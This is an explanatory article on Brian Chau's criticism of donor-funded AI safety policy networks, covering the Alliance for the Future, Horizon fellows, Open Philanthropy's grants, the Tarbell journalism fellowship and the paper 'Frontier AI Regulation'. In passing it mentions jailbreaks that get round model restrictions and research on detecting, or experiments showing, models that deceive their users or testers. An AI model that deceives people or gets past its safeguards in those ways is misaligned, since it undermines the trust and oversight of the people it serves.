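# Brian Chau's criticism of the effective altruist network in AI policy

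## Who is Brian Chau, and which organisations does Chau criticise?

Brian Chau is a writer and former machine learning engineer who co-founded the Alliance for the Future, a Washington nonprofit that campaigns against AI regulation. Since 2023 Chau has argued that a small group of wealthy donors funds a network of congressional staff, think tanks and advocacy groups that exaggerates the dangers of AI. The donors have ties to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good. Chau says only a government with authoritarian powers could enforce the policies this network wants.

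### Career and the Alliance for the Future

Chau trained in pure mathematics and graduated from the University of Waterloo in Canada. According to The Jim Rutt Show, a podcast on which he has been a guest several times, he is tied for the youngest Canadian to win gold at the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. He wrote software for a living and wrote about American bureaucracy and political theory in his spare time. His newsletter is called *From the New World*, though some biographies call it *AI Pluralism*, and the two names were in use at overlapping times.

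Chau moved into lobbying after President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which set reporting and testing rules for the largest models. Chau described the decision in *Brian Chau on the Trump Administration and AI*, a February 2025 episode of The Jim Rutt Show. People in the technology industry feared that the order would hurt them, and especially open-source AI, models that anyone may download and modify. They agreed that somebody should respond, but each said they were too busy. Chau volunteered, moved to Washington and co-founded the Alliance in early 2024.

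Alliance for the Future, a US nonprofit whose 501(c)(4) tax status allows unlimited lobbying, set out its purpose in a manifesto on Chau's newsletter. The group promised to oppose "the escalating panic around AI" and warned of a "well-funded opposition" that could "strangle AI in its crib". Its programme is based on the principle that the law should punish harmful acts such as fraud or identity theft, whatever tool the criminal used, rather than regulate the tool. On this view, licensing AI makes no more sense than licensing statistics. The group also criticised regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the firms or groups it is meant to restrain. It argued that established companies welcome new agencies and licensing schemes because these lock out competitors.

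Much of Chau's case depends on how he reads documents, and one passage in the manifesto claims more than its source supports. The manifesto blames the Biden order for the political slant of Google's Gemini model, whose image generator had produced racially diverse Nazis. As proof, it states that Google's technical paper cites the order as a motive for its content policies. In the sentence the manifesto quotes, however, Google wrote that it had selected external groups for their expertise in various areas, including those named in the order. This shows that Google had the order in mind when it chose outside experts, but not that the order shaped what Gemini would draw. Chau repeated the stronger claim to Jim Rutt a year later and called it a direct link.

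Alliance for the Future's *About Us* page lists three board members. Perry Metzger, the chairman, is a computer scientist who runs an AI startup. Jon Askonas teaches politics at the Catholic University of America. Guillaume Verdon runs Extropic, an AI hardware company, and founded effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement that favours faster AI development and opposes most attempts to restrain it. Two of the three therefore have a commercial interest in light regulation, which is relevant to the Alliance's complaints about its opponents' money. Chau used a milder slogan than Verdon's, "informed AI optimism", on Upstream's *Brian Chau on Spreading Informed AI Optimism*, an April 2024 podcast episode with the AI commentator Nathan Labenz.

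Chau no longer runs the Alliance. He was still its executive director on 29 January 2025, when he appeared on Razib Khan's podcast Unsupervised Learning (2025), and he was still speaking for the group on Rutt's programme on 11 February. By March 2026 the Alliance listed him among its alumni, as "Former Executive director", so he left at some point in those thirteen months. Neil Siefring, a senior fellow, signed a coalition letter to Congress on the Alliance's behalf, which Independent Women (2026) published on 28 January 2026. That may mean that Chau had left by then, though a senior fellow can sign for a group that still has a director. The Alliance describes Chau as the current author of *AI Pluralism* and mentions no new post.

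The Alliance has carried on without Chau, so none of the following documents is evidence of what he himself believes. Alliance for the Future (2025) wrote to Senate leaders in May 2025 in support of federal preemption, a pause on new state laws specific to AI. It later welcomed President Trump's national AI framework in *AFTF Applauds the National Policy Framework for AI*. *The Case for Human Centered Acceleration*, an undated statement of principles, accepts "sensible guardrails" and "evidence-based adjustments", and its tone is softer than the manifesto's.

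Chau has also drawn criticism for his past statements about race and sex. Transformer reported on them soon after the Alliance began, in *Alliance for the Future director Brian Chau has history of racist, sexist remarks*. One example was a January 2024 post on AI deepfakes in which, according to Transformer, Chau falsely called George Floyd a "domestic abuser". The report is relevant to Chau's reputation and to how willing lawmakers might be to work with him, but not to whether he is right about grants, fellowships and bills.

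### Why Chau thinks the danger is small

Chau rejects the fear that an AI system far more capable than people, and with the wrong goals, might do catastrophic damage before anyone could stop it. This fear stems from the alignment problem, the difficulty of making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its makers intend. Chau explained his view in March 2024 on CSPI's *The Threat of AI Regulation with Brian Chau* (2024), a podcast hosted by the writer Richard Hanania. He argued that many "doomers", his word for people who expect such a catastrophe, reason from flawed analogies and know little about the technology. He said they also make the public needlessly gloomy about a tool that could do a great deal for software and biotechnology.

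Chau's criticism rests on a technical forecast he published in spring 2023, when GPT-4 was new. *Diminishing Returns in Machine Learning* argued that AI progress follows an S-curve, fast in the middle and flat at the top, and that the flat part was near. Chau also posted the essay to the Effective Altruism Forum, as *Diminishing returns in machine learning part 1*, and told readers there that effective altruists generally overestimate the speed of AI development. At this stage he was trying to persuade the movement as well as attack it.

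Training a model consists mostly of multiplying large grids of numbers, and a computer can do many of those multiplications at once. Ordinary processors were bad at this. Graphics chips were much better, and in the 2010s engineers wrote software and designed chips specifically for the purpose. Chau argues that each step removed waste, and compares the older arrangement to a nuclear plant that powers a giant flashlight, which shines on solar panels, which deliver electricity to the public. Removing the flashlight brings an enormous gain, but engineers can do it only once.

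After that, further progress requires more hardware, and costs rise steeply. Chau cites an estimate by SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, that training a model with 1 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) would cost about $300 million. Training one with 10 trillion would cost about $30 billion and take more than two years, even on a million of the chips then in use. A model ten times the size costs a hundred times as much because it also needs more training data, and the two increases multiply.

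From this Chau concluded that AI progress was slowing or about to slow, and that economists should assume future systems would be fairly close to those of the day. He put the chance of artificial general intelligence by 2043 below 5%, quoting a definition from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy that requires AI that can learn nearly all economically valuable tasks at roughly human cost. He conceded that his data were far from complete and that continued acceleration was possible but improbable.

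The first two forecasts have proved wrong, since progress sped up after 2023 and the systems of 2026 are far beyond GPT-4. It is too early to judge the 2043 forecast, but it relied on a slowdown that did not happen. The weak point was the assumption that algorithms would stall along with hardware. Chau himself described some of the progress in algorithms when he spoke to Rutt in 2025. OpenAI's o1 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 had become much better at hard scientific questions by working through long chains of intermediate steps, and DeepSeek had reportedly cut training costs at least twentyfold. Two weeks earlier, on Unsupervised Learning, he had still argued that scaling, which means adding more computing power and data, had begun to hit diminishing returns. That can be true while AI as a whole keeps improving quickly, but the 2023 essay made the wider claim that AI progress overall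 would slow.

The forecast mattered to his politics in two ways. If AI is levelling off, a runaway system is unlikely and a regulator has little to prevent. If progress is also fragile, a regulator can easily stop it. Chau's standard example is nuclear power, where, he says, government rules brought progress to a halt. The comparison is reasonable, since American utilities ordered almost no new reactors for decades after the 1970s and a change of policy could not quickly restore the lost industry. But the manifesto overstates it by calling nuclear energy "banned as a policy choice", because American reactors still supply close to a fifth of the country's electricity. High costs and cheap natural gas also held back new plants, so it is hard to tell how much of the decline regulation caused.

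Chau has a different answer to the fear of misuse, such as a chatbot helping somebody make a biological weapon. On The Jim Rutt Show he pointed out that a Google search already turns up formulas for dangerous substances, and asked why the disaster has not happened yet if access to such information is the danger. He traced the worry to the years after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when he thinks Americans learned to suspect their neighbours of terrorism and the state learned to treat people as guilty until proven innocent. His argument works well against a model that only repeats what a search engine finds, but less well against one that can correct a novice's mistakes at each step of a laboratory procedure. Testing is needed to find out how far a given model can do this, and the answer changes as models improve.

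Chau told Rutt that he fears an economy that depends on AI controlled by a handful of people, much as a few people control the oil in Saudi Arabia. This is why he treats safety rules as a threat in themselves and cares so much about open-source models. In his view, a rule that only three companies can afford to obey would create the concentration of control that ought to concern people.

### Effective altruism and the four organisations

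Effective altruism (EA) developed around questions about charity, such as which programme saves the most lives for a given sum and which problems other donors overlook. Much of its money goes to global health and farm animal welfare. Some of its donors prioritise existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects, and consider advanced AI one of its main sources.

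The reasoning that leads donors from malaria nets to AI is to multiply the size of a harm by its probability. By this reasoning, a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing all 8 billion people alive counts as heavily as the certain loss of 8 million. Donors who also count the generations that would never be born arrive at far larger figures. Alexander Berger, who heads the grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that his organisation took up AI about ten years ago because it looked like "a low probability, but a really big outcome". The usual objection is that nobody can measure such a probability, and that a large enough harm will make almost any guess look urgent. Someone who shares Chau's 2023 forecast would put the probability close to zero and find the spending hard to understand.

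Chau's chief target is Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, launched it in 2011 as GiveWell Labs, and their fortune has supplied most of the $7 billion it has given away across all causes. Chau told Rutt that Moskovitz is the leading AI doomer now that Sam Bankman-Fried is in prison. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency executive and EA donor, of fraud in 2023. How closely Coefficient belongs to the EA movement depends partly on how one defines the movement. Berger told Smith that the EA label has "a lot of baggage" and that many of his staff come from outside EA, but also that Coefficient pays for much of the movement's infrastructure. A grant from Coefficient is therefore good evidence of a financial tie, but weaker evidence that the recipient shares EA beliefs.

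The Horizon Institute for Public Service funds technology specialists and places them in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Chau sees these Horizon fellows as a way for donors to reach the people who write laws.

The other two organisations have similar names but are separate. The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) was a Washington advocacy group that published model legislation in 2024 and 2025, which members of Congress could adopt in whole or in part. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) is a research and advocacy nonprofit that co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill on the most capable AI models. If CAIP wanted a federal agency to have a certain power, that doesn't mean CAIS or the California bill proposed it too.

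Chau tends to present all of this as a single story. On The Jim Rutt Show he said that Moskovitz's faction wanted an AI regulator, that organisations funded by Moskovitz had drafted a bill to give it emergency powers, and that the Biden administration, lacking the votes in Congress, tried to build the same thing quietly inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency that sets technical standards. The story contains three separate claims, and each could be true or false regardless of the others. The first is that the network's money buys hidden influence over lawmakers, which depends on the grants, what was disclosed, and what the fellows did in their offices. The second is that the network's policies could work only under a government with authoritarian powers. This can be checked against the policy papers, including whether they recommend a measure or only discuss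 it. The third is that the network's bills prove the charge, which depends on what SB 1047 and CAIP's model law would have allowed officials to do, and within what limits.

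## Do donors' money and the Horizon fellows give the network hidden power?

Most of the evidence that donors have hidden influence over Congress comes from Brendan Bordelon, a reporter at the Washington news outlet Politico, and the people he interviewed. His article of 13 October 2023, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, traced Open Philanthropy's money to the Horizon fellows and to several think tanks. Chau, who co-founded the Alliance a few months later, has talked mainly about Moskovitz and the bills, and has said little about how Horizon works.

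Some of those people have very different politics from Chau's. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who co-wrote the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, feared that talk of extinction would distract Congress from bias, misinformation and lost privacy. Both wanted Congress to deal with AI systems already in use, whereas Chau opposes rules aimed at AI as such. But they agree with him about licences. Raji told Bordelon that only a few companies could cope with a licensing regime, and that it would entrench them.

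### How Horizon pays and places its fellows

Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for what became the first group of Horizon fellows. Bordelon wrote that Open Philanthropy "effectively created" Horizon. Its spokesman, Mike Levine, said, more mildly, that Horizon's founders ran the fellowship as consultants to Open Philanthropy until they could set up a legal entity and pay the fellows themselves. A 1970 law, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, lets nonprofits pay the salaries of people who work in Congress or federal agencies, so a senator's office can gain a specialist without paying the salary.

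By October 2023 the money supported more than a dozen fellows. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, relied on the Democrat Martin Heinrich and the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young for AI legislation. Each of the three had a Horizon fellow who worked on AI or biosecurity. So did Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat who had just proposed licences for advanced AI. His fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Current and former fellows also worked for the House Science Committee, the Senate Commerce Committee and the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State. Semafor's *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* later described the story as being about fellows in Democratic offices, which leaves out Rounds and Young.

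Some of this information was public. Bordelon found many of the placements on Horizon's website, and Open Philanthropy had a public page about the fellowship. But Levine would not tell him how much Open Philanthropy had spent on fellows since the first grant, because the figure was still changing. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder and director, did not answer when Bordelon asked what share of Horizon's current budget came from Open Philanthropy. David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, thought the arrangement looked like an attempt to hide where the money came from. He compared it to a pro-Israel lobby paying for foreign policy staff through a nominally independent foundation.

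Skaggs has a fair point about disclosure, but it applies well beyond Horizon. The Alliance for the Future is a 501(c)(4), so it does not have to name its donors publicly. In 2023, voters could learn more about who paid for Heinrich's AI fellow than the law requires the Alliance to disclose about its own donors.

Tim Stretton, who directs congressional oversight work at the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, took the stricter view that fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has a specific policy interest. He said they also should not draft laws or educate lawmakers on subjects where their backers might gain. He called Horizon's programme a conflict of interest because of Open Philanthropy's ties to OpenAI and Anthropic, which build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time.

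Those ties were real. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. The year before, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had led a $50 million investment in Moskovitz's software company, Asana. Moskovitz joined a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's grants on AI governance, sat on Anthropic's board. Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, was married to Anthropic's president.

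Levine replied that the OpenAI grant paid for safety work and bought no shares, and that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from his Anthropic stake back into philanthropy. Levine also said that rules on frontier models would burden rich companies and help small ones, which would be exempt. Raji and Venkatasubramanian expected the reverse. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark had publicly opposed licensing that June because it looked like picking winners, so the companies with ties to Open Philanthropy did not all want the same law.

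These replies make greed an unlikely motive, but they don't answer the half of Stretton's objection that concerned funders with policy goals. Open Philanthropy openly had such goals. A donor who sincerely believes that AI could kill everyone has at least as strong a reason to influence a bill as one who hopes to make money from it.

But the practice predates Horizon. Levine and Zwetsloot pointed to TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science, which also place technology fellows in Congress. In December 2023 Bordelon reported that Google, Microsoft and other technology companies were helping to pay for AI fellows in Senate offices through the association. Stretton's rule would exclude those fellows too. Congress would then have to hire its own experts, which Zwetsloot told Bordelon would be ideal. Until it does, an office without a funded fellow may have to rely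 on company lobbyists for technical advice.

### From a fellow's desk to a senator's position

The payments and placements are well documented. They would amount to hidden power only if the fellows also shared the donor's views and caused their offices to change position.

The evidence on whether fellows are chosen for their views is mixed. Zwetsloot and Levine both said that nobody screens applicants for their beliefs about long-term AI risk. But Bordelon found a line in an Open Philanthropy document, last updated in August 2022, saying the fellowship would consider candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks". The same document praised ideological diversity and said that applicants need not hold any particular worldview. The line about shared interests was no longer on Horizon's web page when Bordelon wrote.

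A programme can also attract like-minded people without screening for them, since people who already worry about AI are more likely to apply for a fellowship that pays for work on it. The fellows and donors therefore probably share some views, but Bordelon offered no survey or other record of what the fellows believed, and Zwetsloot said the fellows disagreed about existential risk.

Open Philanthropy told applicants that Horizon fellows would help with "drafting legislation" and teach members of Congress and their colleagues about technology. Photographs from a closed Senate forum on AI in September 2023 show at least two fellows, from the offices of Rounds and Heinrich. The offices described more modest roles. Heinrich's spokesperson said his fellow always worked under senior staff. Young's said his fellow specialised in biosecurity and had little to do with AI policy. An aide at the Senate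 Commerce Committee said its fellow, whom the committee had since hired full-time, had worked largely on a law that subsidises chip factories and research. Offices have an obvious reason to play down an outsider's role, and Blumenthal's would not say whether his fellow was working on the licensing plan.

Blumenthal's plan is the closest Bordelon came to showing that a fellow changed an office's position. The senator had a Horizon fellow and proposed licences, which several experts funded by Open Philanthropy also supported. But Altman had publicly urged Congress to license advanced AI, so Blumenthal could have picked up the idea without his staff's help. Bordelon didn't have a draft with the fellow's changes in it or an account from a colleague who watched the senator change his mind, which is the kind of evidence he would need to show that the fellow mattered.

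His best evidence of quiet lobbying is an email that Jeff Alstott, an information scientist at the think tank RAND, sent in April 2023 to members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations. The email contained a detailed licensing proposal. Alstott wrote that he had already shared it with about 40 congressional staff of both parties, and he asked the recipients to keep the document and its authorship off the public internet. Forty staff members is a wide readership for a plan that voters had no way to know about. RAND's spokesman confirmed the email and said the proposal was not yet final.

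RAND had accepted $5.5 million from Open Philanthropy that month for research on AI risk, and accepted another $10 million in May for biosecurity. Its spokesman said no funder could influence its findings. The timing does not prove otherwise, because Alstott may have held his views long before the grant. Alstott also testified to a Senate panel that September. Mitt Romney, a Republican senator, said afterwards that testimony from Alstott and others "underscored the fright that exists in my soul", which suggests Romney was already worried.

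Bordelon then reported in December 2023 that RAND had played a key part in Biden's executive order on AI. This matters more for Chau's argument than anything in the Horizon story, since the order brought him to Washington. The report connects a grantee to a government decision, but it does not show whether Open Philanthropy's money changed RAND's advice or only allowed RAND to give more of it.

The think tanks also received far more than Horizon did. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which depends on Open Philanthropy for almost all its funding, received $55 million before its launch in 2019 and another $42 million in 2021, together more than thirty times the first Horizon grant. The centre said it had complete discretion over its research and recommendations, and that some of its researchers focused on present harms. Even if its researchers were free to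 write anything, Open Philanthropy had still decided which subject would have a large institute in Washington.

An Open Philanthropy grantmaker wrote in 2025 that most concrete progress on the worst AI risks had come from dozens of people who worked for years, mostly out of public view. The grantmaker's examples included export controls on chips, government AI safety institutes and safety policies at AI companies. Most policy work happens out of public view, whoever pays for it, so this need not be an admission of hidden power. But it is hard to reconcile with any suggestion that the money has had no effect.

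### Industry lobbyists and the "Doomer Industrial Complex"

Even if the network had taken over Washington in 2023, Bordelon reported in May 2024 that a newer group of lobbyists was gaining the upper hand. IBM and Meta led a loose campaign that also included the chipmaker Nvidia, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch. They argued that AI was mainly a business opportunity and that strict safety rules would help China.

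Jay Obernolte, the Republican who chaired the House task force on AI, spent months talking with IBM and its allies. He told Bordelon that licences for frontier models were "the wrong path" and that more of his colleagues now doubted the danger. His Democratic co-chair, Ted Lieu, had once said that AI left him "freaked out", but he now wanted to know what specific threat a law would prevent. Timing and access are weak evidence here too, since Obernolte and Lieu may simply have found the industry's arguments better. Anyone who takes a few fellows in Senate offices as proof that Open Philanthropy had captured Congress in 2023 would also have to take these conversations as proof that IBM had captured it by 2024.

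In November 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, made a broader version of the charge against the donors. He wrote on X that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had manufactured the public's distrust of AI. He relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of technology and culture who maps organisations that warn about AI. Fortune (2025) reported that Weiss-Blatt had documented hundreds of groups in favour of strict regulation or a halt to advanced AI. She traced much of their money to Moskovitz, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin and Bankman-Fried. By her count these donors had spent more than $1 billion to study or reduce existential risk from AI.

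That is a lot of money, and it supports the part of Chau's story about a small circle of donors, but not Sacks's claim about public opinion. Many people dislike AI for reasons unrelated to grants, such as their jobs, their electricity bills or what a chatbot told their child. Money spent "to study or mitigate" a risk also pays for technical research, such as work on how to detect a model that deceives its users, and little of that research reaches voters.

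Later totals are larger and harder to interpret. In October 2026, Weiss-Blatt put the figure at $2.879 billion in her map of the network. This total is comparable to her earlier count only if both include money already paid and exclude money that donors are projected to give. The Bull Moose Project, a conservative advocacy group, reports the two separately. According to a New York Post passage in Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, the group estimates that a network around Coefficient Giving has spent $5.9 billion, with another $37.8 billion pledged.

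The $5.9 billion is close to the $7 billion that Coefficient has given to all causes, so it cannot be a simple update of Weiss-Blatt's billion and probably includes a good deal that has nothing to do with AI. The same group counted more than $611 million in political donations and said that 99.8% of the candidates who received them were Democrats. Moskovitz pledged $20 million to defeat Donald Trump in 2016, years before AI was an election issue. An estimate of what the network spends on AI politics has to exclude gifts like that one.

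Open Philanthropy objected to Sacks's account, and its staff had already described their grants differently. Levine told Bordelon in 2023 that Open Philanthropy funded many groups that did not share its concern about catastrophe. In late 2024 a member of its AI governance team explained that Open Philanthropy recommends grants and other bodies pay them. The largest payer is Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, which did not consider itself the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI advocacy. The team sent such projects to other donors, and said it had found few good projects of this kind after years of searching. Critics inside the movement replied that Good Ventures supplied nearly all the money that Open Philanthropy influenced, so its reluctance discouraged people from working with the right. The team disputed their figure. Either way, Moskovitz and Tuna's preferences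 affect which AI policy groups can exist, although the couple do not pay for everything.

The industry's political money is easier to recognise as political. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections), began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Nathan Leamer, who complained to the New York Post about a "huge ecosystem" of doomers, runs Build American AI, a group that Leading the Future supports. AI companies' money also goes to the other side. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who favour AI safeguards.

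Some of the industry's spending appears to have been covert, unlike Horizon's. According to the newsletter Obsolete, the journalist Taylor Lorenz and a researcher named Johnston connected Build American AI to two accounts on X. One, "Doomers are dumb", mocked people who fear AI. The other, "John Doomer", posed as one of them and used violent language. Nobody has shown anything comparable about the Horizon fellows, who worked under their own names.

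### The Guardian article and the Tarbell Center

Chau applied the funding argument to journalism in September 2026. He wrote that "AI Doomer megadonors" had paid all six participants in a Guardian article, and complained that readers assumed the six opinions were independent. He called such pieces "Potemkin Articles", after the sham villages that a Russian minister supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

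The Guardian does have a connection to these donors through the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which trains reporters and pays their salaries while they work at established news outlets. Tarbell's *Fellowship* page describes three months of training followed by nine months in a newsroom, and *Applications for the 2026 Tarbell Fellowship are open* lists the Guardian among the previous year's hosts. Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, an entry in a public database of AI safety grants, puts Tarbell's income since 2022 at about $26 million. Coefficient gave 89% of that and Tallinn 8%, so "megadonors" is a fair description of Tarbell's funders.

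Tarbell also hopes to affect policy. In its call for applicants, it said journalists can lead public debate, "drive engagement with specific policy proposals" and hold the large AI companies to account. Its budget is growing, and that October Tani (2026) reported its spending plans in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*.

Others had objected before Chau. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* named the donors and examined how articles by the 2025 fellows covered AI safety and regulation. *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch*, in the partisan newsletter The Dossier, called the fellows stenographers for billionaires. It said they stay in newsrooms for up to two years, but Tarbell says the fellowship lasts nine months.

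None of this establishes Chau's claim about the six. Tarbell's accounts show who funds Tarbell, but a Guardian reporter may or may not be one of its fellows. One would need to know who paid each participant, when, and for what, because "paid by" covers ties of very different strength. A salary from Tarbell during the reporting is a strong tie, a job at a university centre that once accepted a grant from Coefficient is a weaker one, and a travel bursary from years ago hardly counts.

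Even Open Philanthropy's own staff have been mistaken about whom it funds. They once listed colleagues and grantees who had criticised AI companies, and included two writers from Future Perfect, a section of the news site Vox. They had to withdraw both names because Open Philanthropy had never funded Future Perfect.

If Chau is right about all six, though, the Guardian's readers would have good reason to discount the agreement among them. If a donor supports only researchers who already think AI is dangerous, any six of them will agree that it is, and their agreement adds little to what one of them could have said alone. This is true even if the donor never told anyone what to say or changed anyone's mind. The funding wouldn't make the six wrong, either. If one of them described an experiment in which a model deceived its testers, repeating the experiment would be the way to check it.

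A few donors pay for much of the research on catastrophic AI risk, so a reporter who calls six specialists in that field will often reach six people with some link to Moskovitz or Tallinn, even if nobody intends to mislead readers. An editor could address most of Chau's complaint by printing each person's funding next to their name and asking the reporter to call someone paid by neither these donors nor the AI companies.

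## Do the network's policy papers call for authoritarian control?

Chau made the charge of authoritarianism most directly in *No One Disagrees That AI Safety Requires Totalitarianism*, a November 2023 essay in his newsletter. The essay goes through *Frontier AI Regulation*, a policy paper that Anderljung, Barnhart and 22 colleagues had published that July. Chau called the paper "beautiful" because, in his view, people tied to EA had put in writing that only total authoritarianism could protect humanity from AI. He was more conciliatory in early 2024, when he wrote about a second paper, on computer chips.

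### Three problems and Chau's translation

Anderljung and colleagues wanted new rules for frontier models that might seriously threaten public safety, for instance by helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. They gave three reasons why it would not be enough to regulate how hospitals, police forces and other customers use AI.

The "unexpected capabilities problem" is that developers often can't tell what a model can do until they have built it, and sometimes not until the public has used it. Users discovered, for example, that language models solve many more problems when told to reason step by step. The "deployment safety problem" is that nobody knows how to make a model reliably refuse harmful requests. People keep finding "jailbreaks", prompts that get round a model's restrictions. The "proliferation problem" is that a dangerous model can spread quickly, through open release, imitation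 or theft. Meta offered its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and within a week people had posted it on several websites.

"Frontier AI Regulation" proposes safety standards under which a developer would test each model for dangerous abilities, let outside experts check the results, and withhold any model too risky to release. Regulators would rely on reports, audits and whistleblower protections to learn what companies were building. For enforcement, the paper discusses voluntary certificates, an agency with the power to fine, and a requirement for a government licence to release a frontier model and possibly to develop one.

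Chau called the three problems "synonyms for freedom". He redefined unexpected capabilities as the ease of innovating with machine learning, deployment safety as the ease of updating it and building on it, and proliferation as people's First Amendment right to share it. He also called the plan unconstitutional, but didn't expect that to stop officials from trying it.

Two of these translations are partly right. A model with abilities its makers didn't expect may be good at finding medicines as well as poisons, and a model that anyone can copy is useful to students as well as criminals. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged that nearly every attempt to stop bad uses of AI also hinders good ones, and that open-source models can be an important public good. But Chau's version of deployment safety misdescribes the problem. The problem is that a company can't stop its own product from helping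 a criminal, which doesn't make anyone freer.

### Who wrote the paper, and what they asked for

Chau's subtitle describes the paper as "By EAs, For EAs", which fits some of its 24 authors. They thanked Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy and Holden Karnofsky, its former chief executive, for comments, and several worked at institutes that study catastrophic risk. But eight listed an affiliation with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft or the research arm of the AI company Cohere, and two were at a corporate law firm. A note on the first page says that authorship does not imply agreement with every claim.

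OpenAI lists *Frontier AI regulation* (2023) among its own publications. If the paper looks more like the industry's work, the EA label fits it less well, and Chau's other accusation, that the authors wanted regulatory capture to benefit OpenAI and DeepMind, becomes more plausible.

The authors, though, listed capture as a danger rather than a goal. They warned that regulators who depend on companies for expertise may end up favouring them, and that regulation can strengthen established companies even when the regulators are experts. They suggested independent advisers, a wider range of interest groups, and a waiting period before officials take jobs in the industry. Chau distrusts Horizon's fellowships, but the authors praised a similar one, TechCongress, as a promising way for government to gain its own expertise. They saw such schemes as a defence against the influence of companies.

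Chau has a better point about who would write the rules. Under the plan, AI companies would try out safety practices with academics and civil society groups, and these could become standards and eventually law. A company that helped draft a rule would already know how to comply with it, which would give it an advantage over later competitors. The authors proposed remedies that might reduce this advantage, but left their design to whichever government took up the idea.

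The authors thought licensing was "only warranted for the highest-risk AI activities" and said it could place an excessive burden on the AI systems of the time. They expected some loss of innovation and feared that licences would concentrate power in the companies that held them.

Chau also complained that the authors gave real examples of AI's benefits but only their own "hypothetical scenarios" for its dangers. That isn't quite true, because they cited fake social media accounts with AI-generated faces and an experiment in which researchers set a drug-discovery program to look for poisons. The program came up with more than 40,000 candidate molecules, including known chemical weapons. *Paper launch*, an announcement by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank that employed one of the authors, also mentions bias and misinformation as harms that AI had already caused.

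None of this is evidence of a catastrophe. The poison-finding program was a narrow tool, and the paper's definition of frontier AI excludes narrow tools. The paper also acknowledges that no model then in use appeared to have the severe dangers it describes. Chau was therefore right that the case for licences in 2023 relied on forecasts, though his own forecast of a slowdown has been less accurate than the paper's.

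### Do the authors want totalitarianism?

Anderljung and Korinek (2024), who also co-wrote the 2023 paper, went further in *Frontier AI Regulation*, a January 2024 article for the legal website Lawfare. They proposed a new federal body, perhaps inside the Department of Commerce. For the riskiest systems, they suggested a "safety case", in which the company has to convince a regulator that its product is safe enough, much as drug companies do. This reverses the Alliance's principle of punishing harmful acts rather than regulating tools. The reason given in the 2023 paper is that some harms would be so serious that a remedy after the fact would not be enough.

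Anderljung and Korinek expected the rules to apply to only a handful of companies, because a frontier model would soon cost hundreds of millions of dollars. They accepted that this could make the market more concentrated, and wanted governments to subsidise smaller developers and use antitrust law against companies that abused their position.

When the 2023 paper came out, a reader who worried about human extinction called it unambitious. Anderljung replied that the world would need "more intense versions" of its proposals, such as cloud companies checking for a licence before renting out very large amounts of computing power. He added that papers with many authors often end up with weaker recommendations. If Chau suspected that some of the authors wanted more than they had written, he was right. But a licence check on the biggest customers of data centres is far from totalitarian.

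Chau's charge is wrong about what the authors want. Democracies license drugs, aircraft and banks, and the authors listed abuse by "corrupt or authoritarian regimes" among the risks of their plan. Chau himself wrote the confession, shown in quotation marks near the end of his essay, in which the authors call freedom the enemy.

In his title, Chau makes a subtler claim about what AI safety requires, regardless of what anyone wants. If one uncontrolled copy of a model could kill everyone, a rule that most companies obeyed most of the time would be almost worthless, and only a state that watched every computer could keep people safe. Chau wrote that he had met people who accepted this reasoning and its conclusion. The reader who found the paper unambitious accepted part of the reasoning, arguing that a single breach of the rules must never happen. Justin Bullock, one of the authors, answered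 that he knew of no way to guarantee perfect compliance, and that current and near-future models did not call for it. Chau's argument is a serious problem for anyone who believes that one breach would be fatal and also demands certainty that it will never happen, though Bullock, at least, did not demand that certainty.

### Why chips are easier to control than software

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) examined how governments could regulate AI through the chips that companies use to train and run it. Six of its 19 authors had also worked on the 2023 paper. In his reply, *Hardware is Centralized, Software is Decentralized*, Chau agreed with much of the paper's analysis.

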